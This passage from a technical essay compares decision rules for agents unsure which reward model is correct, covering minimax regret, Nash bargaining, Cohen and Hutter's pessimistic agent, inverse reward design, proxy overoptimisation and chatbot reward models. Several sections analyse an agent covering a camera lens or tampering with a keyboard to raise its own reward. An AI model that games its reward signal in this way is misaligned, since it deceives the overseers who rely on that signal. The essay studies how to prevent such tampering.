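More generally, suppose at most q states give false reports. The agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from a state known to be reliable, or from more than 2q different states, since most of their reports must then be true. If this holds for every state, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, its average regret per step goes to zero. The learning may be slow. The proof uses an agent that moves at random, and gives an upper bound on the expected learning time of about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for 100 states, four actions and journeys of up to ten steps. An agent that explores sensibly should need far fewer.

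Designers could likewise point several cameras at the magic box. If an agent knew that at most two of five cameras could be wrong, it would recover the box's number from the majority reading, even with a card in front of one lens. It would still have no evidence against the candidate that defines reward as the majority reading. But to act on that candidate, it would have to cover three lenses instead of one.

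## Rules that do not average, compared on the same choice

When an agent divides a resource between two candidates with linear returns, at credences of 0.6 and 0.4, maximising the weighted average gives everything to candidate 1. If candidate 2 is correct, the agent ends up with nothing. Anyone who finds this too harsh can choose a policy π by some other rule:

- *Maximin* maximises the worst value, min_i V_i(π).
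- *Minimax regret* minimises the largest regret, max_i [V_i* − V_i(π)].
- The *Nash product* rule maximises Π_i (V_i(π) − d_i)^{w_i}, where d_i is a baseline value for candidate i, here 0.
- *Random choice* picks candidate i with probability w_i and follows the best policy for it.

The table applies each rule to the split. The last column repeats the calculation with candidate 2's values multiplied by ten.

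| Rule | Value on candidate 1 | Value on candidate 2 | Weighted average | Candidate 1's share after the change of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Nash product | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Random choice (expected values) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.6 |

Maximin and minimax regret agree on the original split only because both candidates range from 0 to 1. After the change of scale, maximin moves the resource towards candidate 1, where values are now lower, and minimax regret moves it towards candidate 2, where the possible loss is larger. The scale doesn't affect the Nash product or random choice. This is an advantage if the scale is arbitrary, but it means both rules discard real information if the data show that candidate 2 gives ten times the reward.

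### Planning for the worst candidate

Under maximin, the agent can expect at least the worst-case value it planned for, whichever candidate is correct. In the split, that value is 0.5. The rule uses no credences, so a designer can apply it to a list of candidates without knowing how likely each one is to be correct.

The drawback of maximin is that the choice depends only on the candidate with the lowest values. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.4 on both candidates, and acting is worth 1 on candidate 1 and 0.39 on candidate 2. Maximin then selects doing nothing, even if the agent is almost certain that candidate 1 is correct. If we add a third candidate on which every policy is worth 0, the worst value of every policy becomes 0, and maximin can't distinguish between them.

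Minimax regret handles both cases better. The largest regret is 0.01 for acting and 0.6 for doing nothing, so the agent acts. The third candidate makes no difference because no policy has any regret on it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this rule for problems where a designer knows only bounds on the rewards. They describe it as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function that gives that policy the most regret. If the largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ for any rewards within the bounds.

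But minimax regret also ignores credences. In the box and camera example, if the agent can only work, hang the card or do nothing, it minimises its maximum regret by working with probability one third and hanging the card over the lens with probability two thirds. It does this even if it gives the proximal model a credence of one in a million. Under maximin the agent always works, because work is worth 0.6 on both models and the card is worth only 0.4 on the distal one.

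Minimax regret is a form of averaging that uses the least favourable weights in place of the agent's credences. These weights are the credences at which perfect information has the highest value. By the minimax theorem described earlier, that value equals the smallest achievable maximum regret. At these weights, no policy has an average regret below that value, and the minimax-regret policy's average can't be above it, because an average never exceeds its largest term. The minimax-regret policy therefore maximises the weighted average at these weights. For the box and the camera, the weights are one third on the proximal model and two thirds on the distal model, so an agent that uses minimax regret acts as if it were only 67% sure of the distal model, even when it is 99% sure.

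A weighted average may not determine the choice. In the resource split, both weights are one half, so every division averages 0.5. Only the even division minimises the largest regret, because it is the only one with equal regret under both candidate reward models.

The minimax-regret rule helps Regan and Boutilier most when somebody can answer questions about the rewards, and this benefit disappears when nobody can. They generated 20 random problems with ten states and five actions each, and used the minimax-regret solution to choose yes-or-no questions about the size of individual rewards. On average, fewer than 100 questions were enough to find a policy with no regret. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

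The computation is also harder. Regan and Boutilier's exact method needs a whole-number variable for every state-action pair, which limits it to small problems. An approximation gave average errors well under 10%. The general problem has been shown to be intractable, and Oh and Kim (2012) respond with a faster algorithm in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*.

### Bargaining and drawing lots

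Most of the writing on bargaining and random choice is about people who are unsure which ethical theory is correct, but the mathematics applies easily to reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), each theory has a function that serves as a reward function, and the agent has a credence in each theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as if they were negotiators. John Nash's solution to a bargaining problem maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the credence, so that likelier theories have more influence. Taking logarithms turns the product into

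Σ_i w_i log(V_i(π) − d_i).

In the resource split, let x be candidate 1's share. With both baselines at 0, the weighted sum of log gains, 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), is highest when 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the rule never leaves a candidate with no gain if some available policy gives every candidate a gain.

When people bargain, the baseline is what happens if they fail to agree. Candidate reward models have no equivalent outcome, so the designer has to choose the baselines. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options, including each theory's worst available value, and find none of them clearly right. The choice affects the result, since raising d₁ from 0 to 0.3 would raise candidate 1's share from 0.6 to 0.72.

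They also question how the rule is cautious. In their example, James is unsure whether to give his money to poverty relief or to animal welfare. Splitting the money by credence maximises the Nash product, but so does tossing a coin weighted by credence and giving everything to one cause, because the rule takes the logarithm only after working out the expected value on each theory. Most people who want to split their donations would not be as happy with the coin toss.

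The rule's result also depends on how the agent divides up its decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories, one on which the donation matters far more and one on which the killing does. If she applies the rule to both choices together, she lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she applies it to each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin both times, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. Averaging leads to the better outcome either way, but an agent that acts step by step and uses this rule would have to apply it once, to complete policies, to get the same result.

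Random choice has the same expected values as the Nash product in the resource split, but it can do much worse when a good compromise exists. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a flood that threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and kills the others. If the rescuer blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. The rescuer thinks two moral theories are equally likely. One counts a canary as much as a giraffe, and the other counts it a quarter as much.

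The first theory favours saving the canaries, for a score of 20, and the second favours saving the giraffes, for a score of 10. Picking a theory at random gives an expected score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft gives 18 and 9, which is better on both. (Kaczmarek and colleagues' table has 16 and 8, which doesn't match the numbers of animals they give but leads to the same conclusion.) The Nash product, with baselines of 0, selects blocking neither shaft.

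They use the case to argue against proportional division, a rule similar to random choice in which one divides one's resources in proportion to one's credences. Here that would mean partly blocking both shafts, which kills every animal. They still find proportional division attractive for donations and develop a bargaining rule meant to keep it where it works.

Other rules limit the influence of extreme candidates without aiming for a compromise. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes credence-weighted versions of the median and of the trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging. It proves that the median rule prevents a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes from determining the choice. In the resource split, though, candidate 1 has more than half the credence, so the weighted median always equals the value candidate 1 assigns. The agent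 therefore gives candidate 1 everything, as it would if it maximised the average.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging. They think the best argument against this conclusion is that tiny credences are somewhat less likely to determine the choice under bargaining.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Ordinary maximin lets any wild hypothesis on the list determine the choice. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use credences to shorten the list. Their world-models predict rewards as well as observations, so each one includes a candidate reward model. At every step, the agent does the following:

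1. It ranks its world-models by current credence and takes them from the top until their total credence exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set.
3. It considers deferring to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide, it draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to its credences, and works out what the mentor would earn there. It defers if that is more than its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

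Cohen and Hutter prove two kinds of result about this agent, the first about its performance. If the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses, and the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, then in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor also goes to zero.

The pessimistic agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

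The second result, on safety, applies to any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, if a computation of limited complexity could recognise E from the agent's history. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice.

The proof uses two world-models that the agent can't tell apart unless a disaster, E, happens. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a model that is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of the agent's credences in them doesn't change before then. The models that the agent leaves out of its set have a total credence below 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set if its credence is more than 1 − β. The worst-case value of causing E is then 0, so the agent either finds an action with a positive worst-case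 value or defers to the mentor.

The credence in μ could fall through bad luck, and the credence in μ_E would fall with it. Cohen and Hutter bound the probability of this, and their bound simplifies to

probability that the agent never causes E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior credence in the twin. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. With a β of 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing unless the twin starts with a credence above 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would typically raise the agent's credence in the true model before it takes over.

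### Whether pessimism stops the agent from covering the lens

In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter compare their pessimistic agent with one that averages. They consider two world-models, one in which reward is whatever someone types at a keyboard or a camera records, and a benign one in which reward is how satisfied the operators are. An averaging agent would gain from interfering with the keyboard to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set judges interference by the lower of the two values the models assign it. The benign model's value would presumably be low, because interference would make the operators unhappy.

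In the box and camera example, an averaging agent that can hang the card and then go back to work will do so unless it is almost certain of the distal model. A pessimistic agent compares worst-case values, which are 0.6 for honest work and 0.5998 for hanging the card, so it works honestly.

The margin is so small that a slight change reverses the choice. Suppose the box's display is about to dim, so that the camera will misread 0.6 as 0.5 but still read a bright card as 1. Honest work then has a worst-case value of 0.5, so the pessimistic agent hangs the card. The margin would be wider if the operators objected to interference. If interference were worth only 0.1 on the benign model, for example, the agent would keep working even with the dim display.

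The comparison also requires the benign model to stay in the set. The agent won't refute that model itself, because it doesn't run the experiment, but an accident could refute it. If somebody else's card drifted in front of the lens and the reward followed the card, the agent could lose its reason for restraint. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, but they recommend taking the worrying argument more seriously than the reassuring one.

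### What the pessimism costs

At the very high values of β that the safety theorem needs, the agent's set includes, for a great many unprecedented events, a model that matches another until the event happens and then predicts disaster. The proof does not distinguish good events, such as the first cure for a disease, from bad ones, such as the first catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter prove that with high probability, causing such an event for the first time has no instrumental use for the agent. They also mention earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

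The agent's behaviour can change abruptly with the threshold. In the resource split, when β is below 0.6, only candidate 1 is in the set, so the agent gives it everything. At 0.6 or above, candidate 2 joins the set and the agent divides the resource equally. A very unlikely candidate with bounded rewards has little effect on an averaging agent, but here a candidate that can determine the choice from just inside the set loses all influence if it falls just outside.

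The agent's safety also depends on the mentor, because the safety theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, and once one has happened, the agent may cause it again. When every policy has a worst-case value of 0, only the mentor can act. The proofs don't limit how long the agent will need help or how badly it may do in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments, because one mistake can be irreversible. They also have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

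### Worst-case choice with guarantees for finite time

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, do obtain guarantees for finite time, in a more restricted setting. Their agent chooses an action in each of T rounds. A model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, so it doesn't have to give exact probabilities. The environment may pick a different distribution from the set each time, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict how objects move but can only narrow down what people will do.

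The value of an action on a model M is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, written f^M(a). The agent's regret is

T × max_a f^M(a) − the total reward it expects to collect,

in the worst environment that fits M. An agent with low regret on every model therefore does about as well as if it had known the most favourable correct model and had planned for the worst within it. If the environment turns out to be friendlier than the worst case, it can do better.

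The paper proves an upper bound on regret of about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for repeated episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. The earlier bound was about H² times the cube root of SAT². With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound grows tenfold and the old one about 22-fold. Both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient one can match the bound.

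These guarantees are possible because the limits on the environment are the same in every round, so a mistake can't permanently reduce what the agent can secure later. They also assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. The framework therefore covers an agent that can never determine how its environment behaves, but not two candidate reward models that assign different rewards to the same observations.

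### Should the agent have one exact objective?

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues for a more basic change, in which a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives has a partial ranking of outcomes, or probabilities over several complete rankings, instead of an exact objective that ranks every outcome. The argument starts from theorems in ethics which show that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies several conditions that most people find compelling. One such condition rules out preferring a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, very happy one. In the proofs, the conditions together require a cycle, in which each population is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

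Using probabilities doesn't remove the conflict, because any complete ranking breaks at least one of the n + 1 comparisons in such a cycle. The probabilities of breaking each comparison therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/(n + 1) or more, which is 25% for a cycle of four. Eckersley suggests acting on the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin and asking for supervision otherwise, or choosing at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives.

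The mean-reward theorem is a problem for that conjecture. An agent that averages over its candidates and has nothing more to learn behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of the average reward function. So uncertainty about the objective gives the agent no reason for restraint that a fixed objective couldn't. If Eckersley's proposal makes a difference, it does so through the decision rule. His probabilities also cover only which outcome is better, not how much better, so there is nothing to average until someone adds that information.

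Defenders of expected utility object that all these alternatives have lower expected value than the best available option. By the agent's own credences, that option has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an even split and 0.52 for the Nash product or random choice. If the agent thinks a value of 0 is disastrous, its utility function should reflect this, and maximising average utility will then produce a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule violates the independence axiom, but they don't count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that truly differs from averaging must violate some axiom of expected utility.

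One common defence of averaging, that gains and losses even out over many choices, is weaker here because the same candidate is correct every time. Over a thousand independent gambles, each with a 60% chance of yielding 1, an agent can rely on a total of about 600. But if the same two candidates apply to a thousand choices, an agent that always favours candidate 1 has a 40% chance of getting nothing from any of them.

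The reply also depends on the credences being accurate. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about ethical theories is enough like ordinary uncertainty for the same rule to apply, since casino winnings have a common unit and ethical theories may not. With reward models, the credences may be just as doubtful. If the evidence supported a credence of only 0.4 in candidate 1, giving it everything would be worth 0.4 on average, while the even split would still be worth 0.5.

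## Experiments in small environments

An experimenter can compare decision rules by fixing a true reward, hiding it from the agent and measuring how much of it the agent collects under each rule. Few experiments do this for averaging. The closest ones use digit images, small grid maps and, in one case, a list of five possible outputs. Researchers designed most of them to demonstrate another rule, so averaging is only a baseline or is missing, and part of the comparison has to be calculated from their results.

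### Eleven actions and a picture of a boot

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. For each picture, the agent chooses one of eleven actions. Ten correspond to the digits, and choosing one earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers interpret it as asking for help, although the agent's only label for it is a number. After training, the agent is shown pictures of clothes or letters and must choose actions without receiving any more rewards.

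The agent's uncertainty is represented by 2,000 neural networks, each a candidate reward model trained to predict the reward of each action. Each network started from different random weights and saw the same pictures in a different order. The networks make nearly the same predictions for digits, but for a boot, one may predict a reward for "three" and another for "eight". The share of networks that predict a given reward serves as the agent's credence in that reward.

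The networks should agree about the help action on any picture, as Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of the paper. A network's last step is to add up features of the picture, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. The help action always gave a reward of 0.25. If training tends at all towards small weights, it therefore pushes those weights towards zero and the constant towards 0.25, so that the output no longer depends on the picture.

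The agent chooses its policy by a rule called k-of-N. It repeatedly draws N networks at random, finds the k on which its current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on the average of those k. With 10-of-10, the agent optimises the plain average of all ten networks drawn, while with 1-of-20 it optimises for the worst of twenty. The experiment also included 1-of-10, 5-of-10 and, as a baseline, agents that each optimise for a single network.

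Averaging can lead an agent to ask for help even if it is not risk-averse. Suppose that, for each digit, a tenth of the networks predict a reward of 1 for that digit and 0 for the other nine. An agent that trusts one network expects a reward of 1 and picks that network's digit. An agent that averages all the networks expects 0.1 from any digit and 0.25 from help, so it asks for help. It picks a digit only if more than a quarter of the networks predict a reward of 1 for it.

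The 1-of-20 agent needs much more agreement among the networks. Suppose nine tenths of them predict a reward for "three" and the rest are spread evenly over the other digits. "Three" is then worth 0.9 on average, but its lowest value among twenty networks is 1 only if all twenty predict that reward, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. That is less than 0.25, so the agent asks for help.

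When it planned for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters, which are 46 and 69 times the single-network rates. The letters it treated as digits were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z. When it had to find one policy for the whole set of pictures, its rate on clothes fell to 29%. The network that is the worst for one picture of clothing is rarely the worst over all ten thousand, so much of the disagreement between networks cancels out before the agent takes the worst case.

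The averaging agent asked for help less often than the cautious agents and more often than the single-network ones. Its exact rate on clothes appears only in a chart, but it must be below 29%, because agents asked for help less often as their rule became less cautious. An averaging agent makes the same choices whether it plans for the pictures separately or together, so on more than 70% of the clothes, the average prediction for some digit was above 0.25. The networks tended to make the same mistakes rather than spread their predictions evenly over the digits, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most candidates share.

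### What the caution was worth

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define no true reward for clothes and letters and judge behaviour there by whether it looks cautious, so their experiment can't show which agent would have earned more on unfamiliar pictures. Digits do have a true reward, and caution reduced how much of it the agent earned. When planning for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 agent labelled 96.87% of test digits correctly and asked for help on 2.83%, which earns about 0.976 per picture. The averaging agent labelled 99.39% correctly and earned about 0.994.

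If asking for help is the only action that earns any reward on a picture of clothes, the 1-of-20 agent earns 0.89 × 0.25, or about 0.22, per such picture. Even if the averaging agent earned nothing on these pictures, it would earn more overall as long as they made up fewer than about one in thirteen of all pictures. Whether caution increases overall reward therefore depends on how often the agent meets something new, which the experiment doesn't model.

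A second task removes the help action. Choosing digit a pays a + 1 if it is right and costs (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. If each digit has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the expected reward is

0.1(a + 1) − 0.9(a + 2)/9 = −0.1,

whatever a is. An averaging agent is therefore indifferent between choosing zero, where a mistake costs 0.22, and choosing nine, where it costs 1.22. The 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower digits on clothes than the less cautious agents did. This would earn more if a boot has no right answer, a situation that never came up in training, where every picture had one. So the worst-case rule can do better than averaging here by guarding against a possibility that the candidates barely represent.

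In a third task, asking for help earns a reward of 0.05 when a signal shows that help is available and a penalty of 11/9 otherwise. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious agents used help much more than the others when it was available and never when it wasn't. Caution lowered accuracy on ordinary digits more than it had before. With help available, the 1-of-20 agent labelled only 84% correctly when it planned for one picture at a time, compared with 99% for the averaging agent.

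Caution also requires enough data. When the researchers repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the digit pictures, the worst-case rules no longer made the agent more cautious. The networks had not learned that asking for help always gives the same reward. With 10% of the pictures, the link between the rule and the agent's caution was even stronger than with the full set.

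The last test was a small driving game. The car gets a reward of 1 for each square it moves forward, a penalty for leaving the road, and a penalty proportional to its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the agents that used the plain average almost always kept driving at full speed, while the cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks applied the collision penalty to obstacles on the road and others didn't, so on average the known reward for speed outweighed the penalty. Here too the paper reports collisions and speeds but no return. The method requires known dynamics and a set of states small enough to evaluate every policy exactly.

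### Lava, and where to put the zero

The idea of planning cautiously over several plausible reward functions goes back at least to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's grid world, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She forgets about lava and tests her reward function only on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava.

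The robot reasons that Alice probably chose a reward function that led to good behaviour on her training maps. Let θ be a list of weights, one for each terrain, and φ the amount of each terrain that a robot following Alice's reward function would cover in training. The robot's credence in θ is proportional to

P(θ) × exp(β θ·φ) / Z(θ),

where P(θ) is its prior credence, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(θ) corrects for reward functions that rate all training behaviour highly. The training maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in θ·φ and drops out of Z(θ) as well. The robot learns nothing about lava and knows that it has learned nothing.

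The mean-reward theorem, restated in the paper's appendix, implies that a robot maximising average reward could not take its uncertainty about lava into account. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the mean weight on lava is 0. The robot would treat lava as neutral ground, better than grass, and would drive across it whenever that route was shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward functions from its credences and plan for the worst of them.

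This robot drove into lava in a much smaller fraction of runs than one that took Alice's reward function literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. All the robots did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. But the experiment didn't include a robot that averaged the candidate reward functions, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping several candidates and how much from planning for the worst one. The environment also favours pessimism because the new terrain is always bad. The paper acknowledges that the same robot would avoid unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

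Another version resembles the box and the camera. Two sensors give the same reading for every square in training, but on the test map one sensor reads some squares as the target and the other reads them as grass. The literal robot may go to these disputed squares if they are closer. The worst-case robot goes to a square that both sensors read as the target. Averaging would probably have been enough here. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, a disputed square averages 0.4 at equal credence and an undisputed target averages 1, so the robot would take the disputed square only if it was much closer.

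The worst-case planner had a problem that averaging doesn't have. The choice of zero for a terrain feature is arbitrary, and changing it adds a different constant to the values on each candidate. Suppose two routes have these values:

| Route | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Worst value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| South | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| North, measured from south | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
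| South, measured from south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows subtract each candidate's value for the southern route. Each candidate still rates the same route higher by the same amount, and the northern route still leads by 0.5 on average, but the worst-case choice switches from north to south. In general, a worst-case planner that sets one option to zero on every candidate will switch from that option only to one that no candidate rates lower. The data can't determine where zero should be either, because the shift doesn't change the robot's credences.

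The candidates needed a common reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. The first gives the starting position the same value under every candidate, which tends to make the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second does the same with the average terrain from training, which makes the robot look for a route like the ones Alice tested. The third compares each route with all the other routes available under the same candidate. The training average worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary from case to case. They compared the options on two of the environments later used in the main experiment, which may make the result look better than it should.

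In these experiments, it was also much safer to take the worst sampled reward function separately at each step than once for the whole route. A planner that does this needs only one sampled function to penalise lava in order to avoid it, and can use a different one as the worst case for another terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes such planners as aiming to find actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled functions, which isn't quite the same rule. If every function gives a square −5, its reward doesn't vary, but a worst-case planner will still avoid it.

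### Cake, toast and dough

In Lavaland the candidates come from a single source. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Rohin Shah and Herke van Hoof, starts with two sources that conflict. Alice says that she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. A method that relies on what she says will be confident that she prefers toast, and a method that relies on what she does will be confident that she prefers cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods, but every reward function is then very improbable, because each one is a bad fit to at least one source. At least one of the two methods must be making a false assumption about Alice, so the paper looks for a wider spread of candidates. It asks for four properties:

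- The spread should include reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other, in case each source is wrong about different things.
- It should include the compromises between the two, such as a flight that is neither the cheapest nor the fastest.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the candidates should too.
- Neither source's preferred behaviour should dominate the spread.

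No method in the paper has all four. The seven it compares include adding the two reward functions, which is a weighted average up to scale, and a new method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). MIRD simulates agents that follow one reward function or the other, mixes their behaviour in a random proportion, and infers a reward function that would produce the mixture. It repeats this to get a set of candidates. The paper proves that an agent following any candidate does at least as well on the true reward as one following the worse of the two original reward functions, which is a weak guarantee if both are bad.

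The tests take place in a small kitchen where the agent makes a series of irreversible choices. Flour can become dough or pasta, and dough can become cake or toast. The agent seeks expected reward but is penalised for any action that would reduce the reward it could later get under the candidate reward functions. In one test, the first source gives a reward of between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake only, and the second gives 1 for toast only. The desired behaviour is to make dough and stop until the agent knows more. The agent that added the two rewards always made toast. Agents using MIRD or a variant of it were the least likely to make toast, although they sometimes did nothing because the inferred rewards penalised dough.

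This is swamping, but stopping at dough makes sense only if someone may still tell the agent which food is wanted. If no one ever will, dough is worth nothing under either reward source, and the agent might as well make the food with the higher total reward.

In another test, the only one where both sources agree on cake, they give it rewards of 1 and about 0.1. Six of the methods make the cake. The seventh uses a bell curve centred on the average of the two rewards, 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This wider spread of credence leaves about a 22% chance that the reward for cake is negative, so the agent refuses to bake it even though its sources agree.

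The kitchen experiments have no hidden true reward, so the researchers specify the desired behaviour for each test. In one pair of tests, the rewards are the same but the desired behaviours are opposite. Both reward sources give 1 for pasta, while one gives 3 for cake and the other gives 3 for toast. In the first test, either source might be wrong about any food, so the agent should keep the flour. In the second, the sources are assumed to be right that pasta isn't the best choice, so the agent should make dough. Four methods pass the first test and fail the second. Without a true reward to compare against, the results, from five random seeds, show how each method behaves but not which would earn more reward.

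### When every candidate is partly wrong

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a very small example with an explicit true reward. A system can produce five outputs, and two imperfect scores, or proxies, stand in for the true reward. The true reward and both proxies are on a scale from 0 to 1. Wahi optimises each proxy separately. The last column is an added calculation.

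| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Before optimisation, the expected true reward is 0.3085. One way to optimise a proxy is to multiply each output's probability by exp(λ × its score) and rescale the results to sum to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimisation. With proxy A, the true reward rises to about 0.67 as output c becomes more common, then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20 as d and e replace it. Another way is to draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. With proxy A, the true reward rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. With proxy B, both methods reduce the true reward from the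 start, and in the limit they leave only output a, whose true reward is 0.

Neither proxy exceeds 1, yet optimising them still loses most or all of the available 0.9. Bounding the rewards limits how much one candidate can outweigh another, but a candidate can still badly overrate a particular output, and a single such output can make a strong optimiser fail.

Averaging the two proxies with equal credence works very well in this example, because output c has the highest average and is also the best output. At λ = 20, the same calculation gives an expected true reward of 0.89 for the average, compared with 0.40 for proxy A and 0.09 for proxy B. The agent would choose c at any credence in proxy A between about 6% and 79%. Above 79% it switches to e, and the true reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Maximin, which chooses the output with the highest worst score, also selects c, so the example doesn't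 favour averaging over maximin.

Wahi chose the five outputs to illustrate how optimisation methods differ, and says they are not evidence of how often such failures happen in real systems. Neither proxy in this example is the true reward, so the average succeeds because the proxies are wrong about different outputs, not because it gives weight to a correct candidate. Proxy A overrates d and e, proxy B overrates a, and both are nearly right about c. If proxy B gave output e a score above 0.65 instead of 0.10, e would have the highest average, and optimising the average would again result in a true reward of 0.1.

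## Experiments and practice with language models

People who train chatbots can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they learn one from *preference data*. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, then learns to predict their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is

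σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them, and if y scores 2 higher, it predicts that 88% will prefer y. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. Most trainers also subtract a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from where they started. A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

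Many different reward models fit the same preferences. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much these models differ. They trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models for each task. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size predicted 71.4% of raters' choices on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But two reward models from different copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new summaries was best. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement, because the policy moved towards outputs unlike those the raters had compared.

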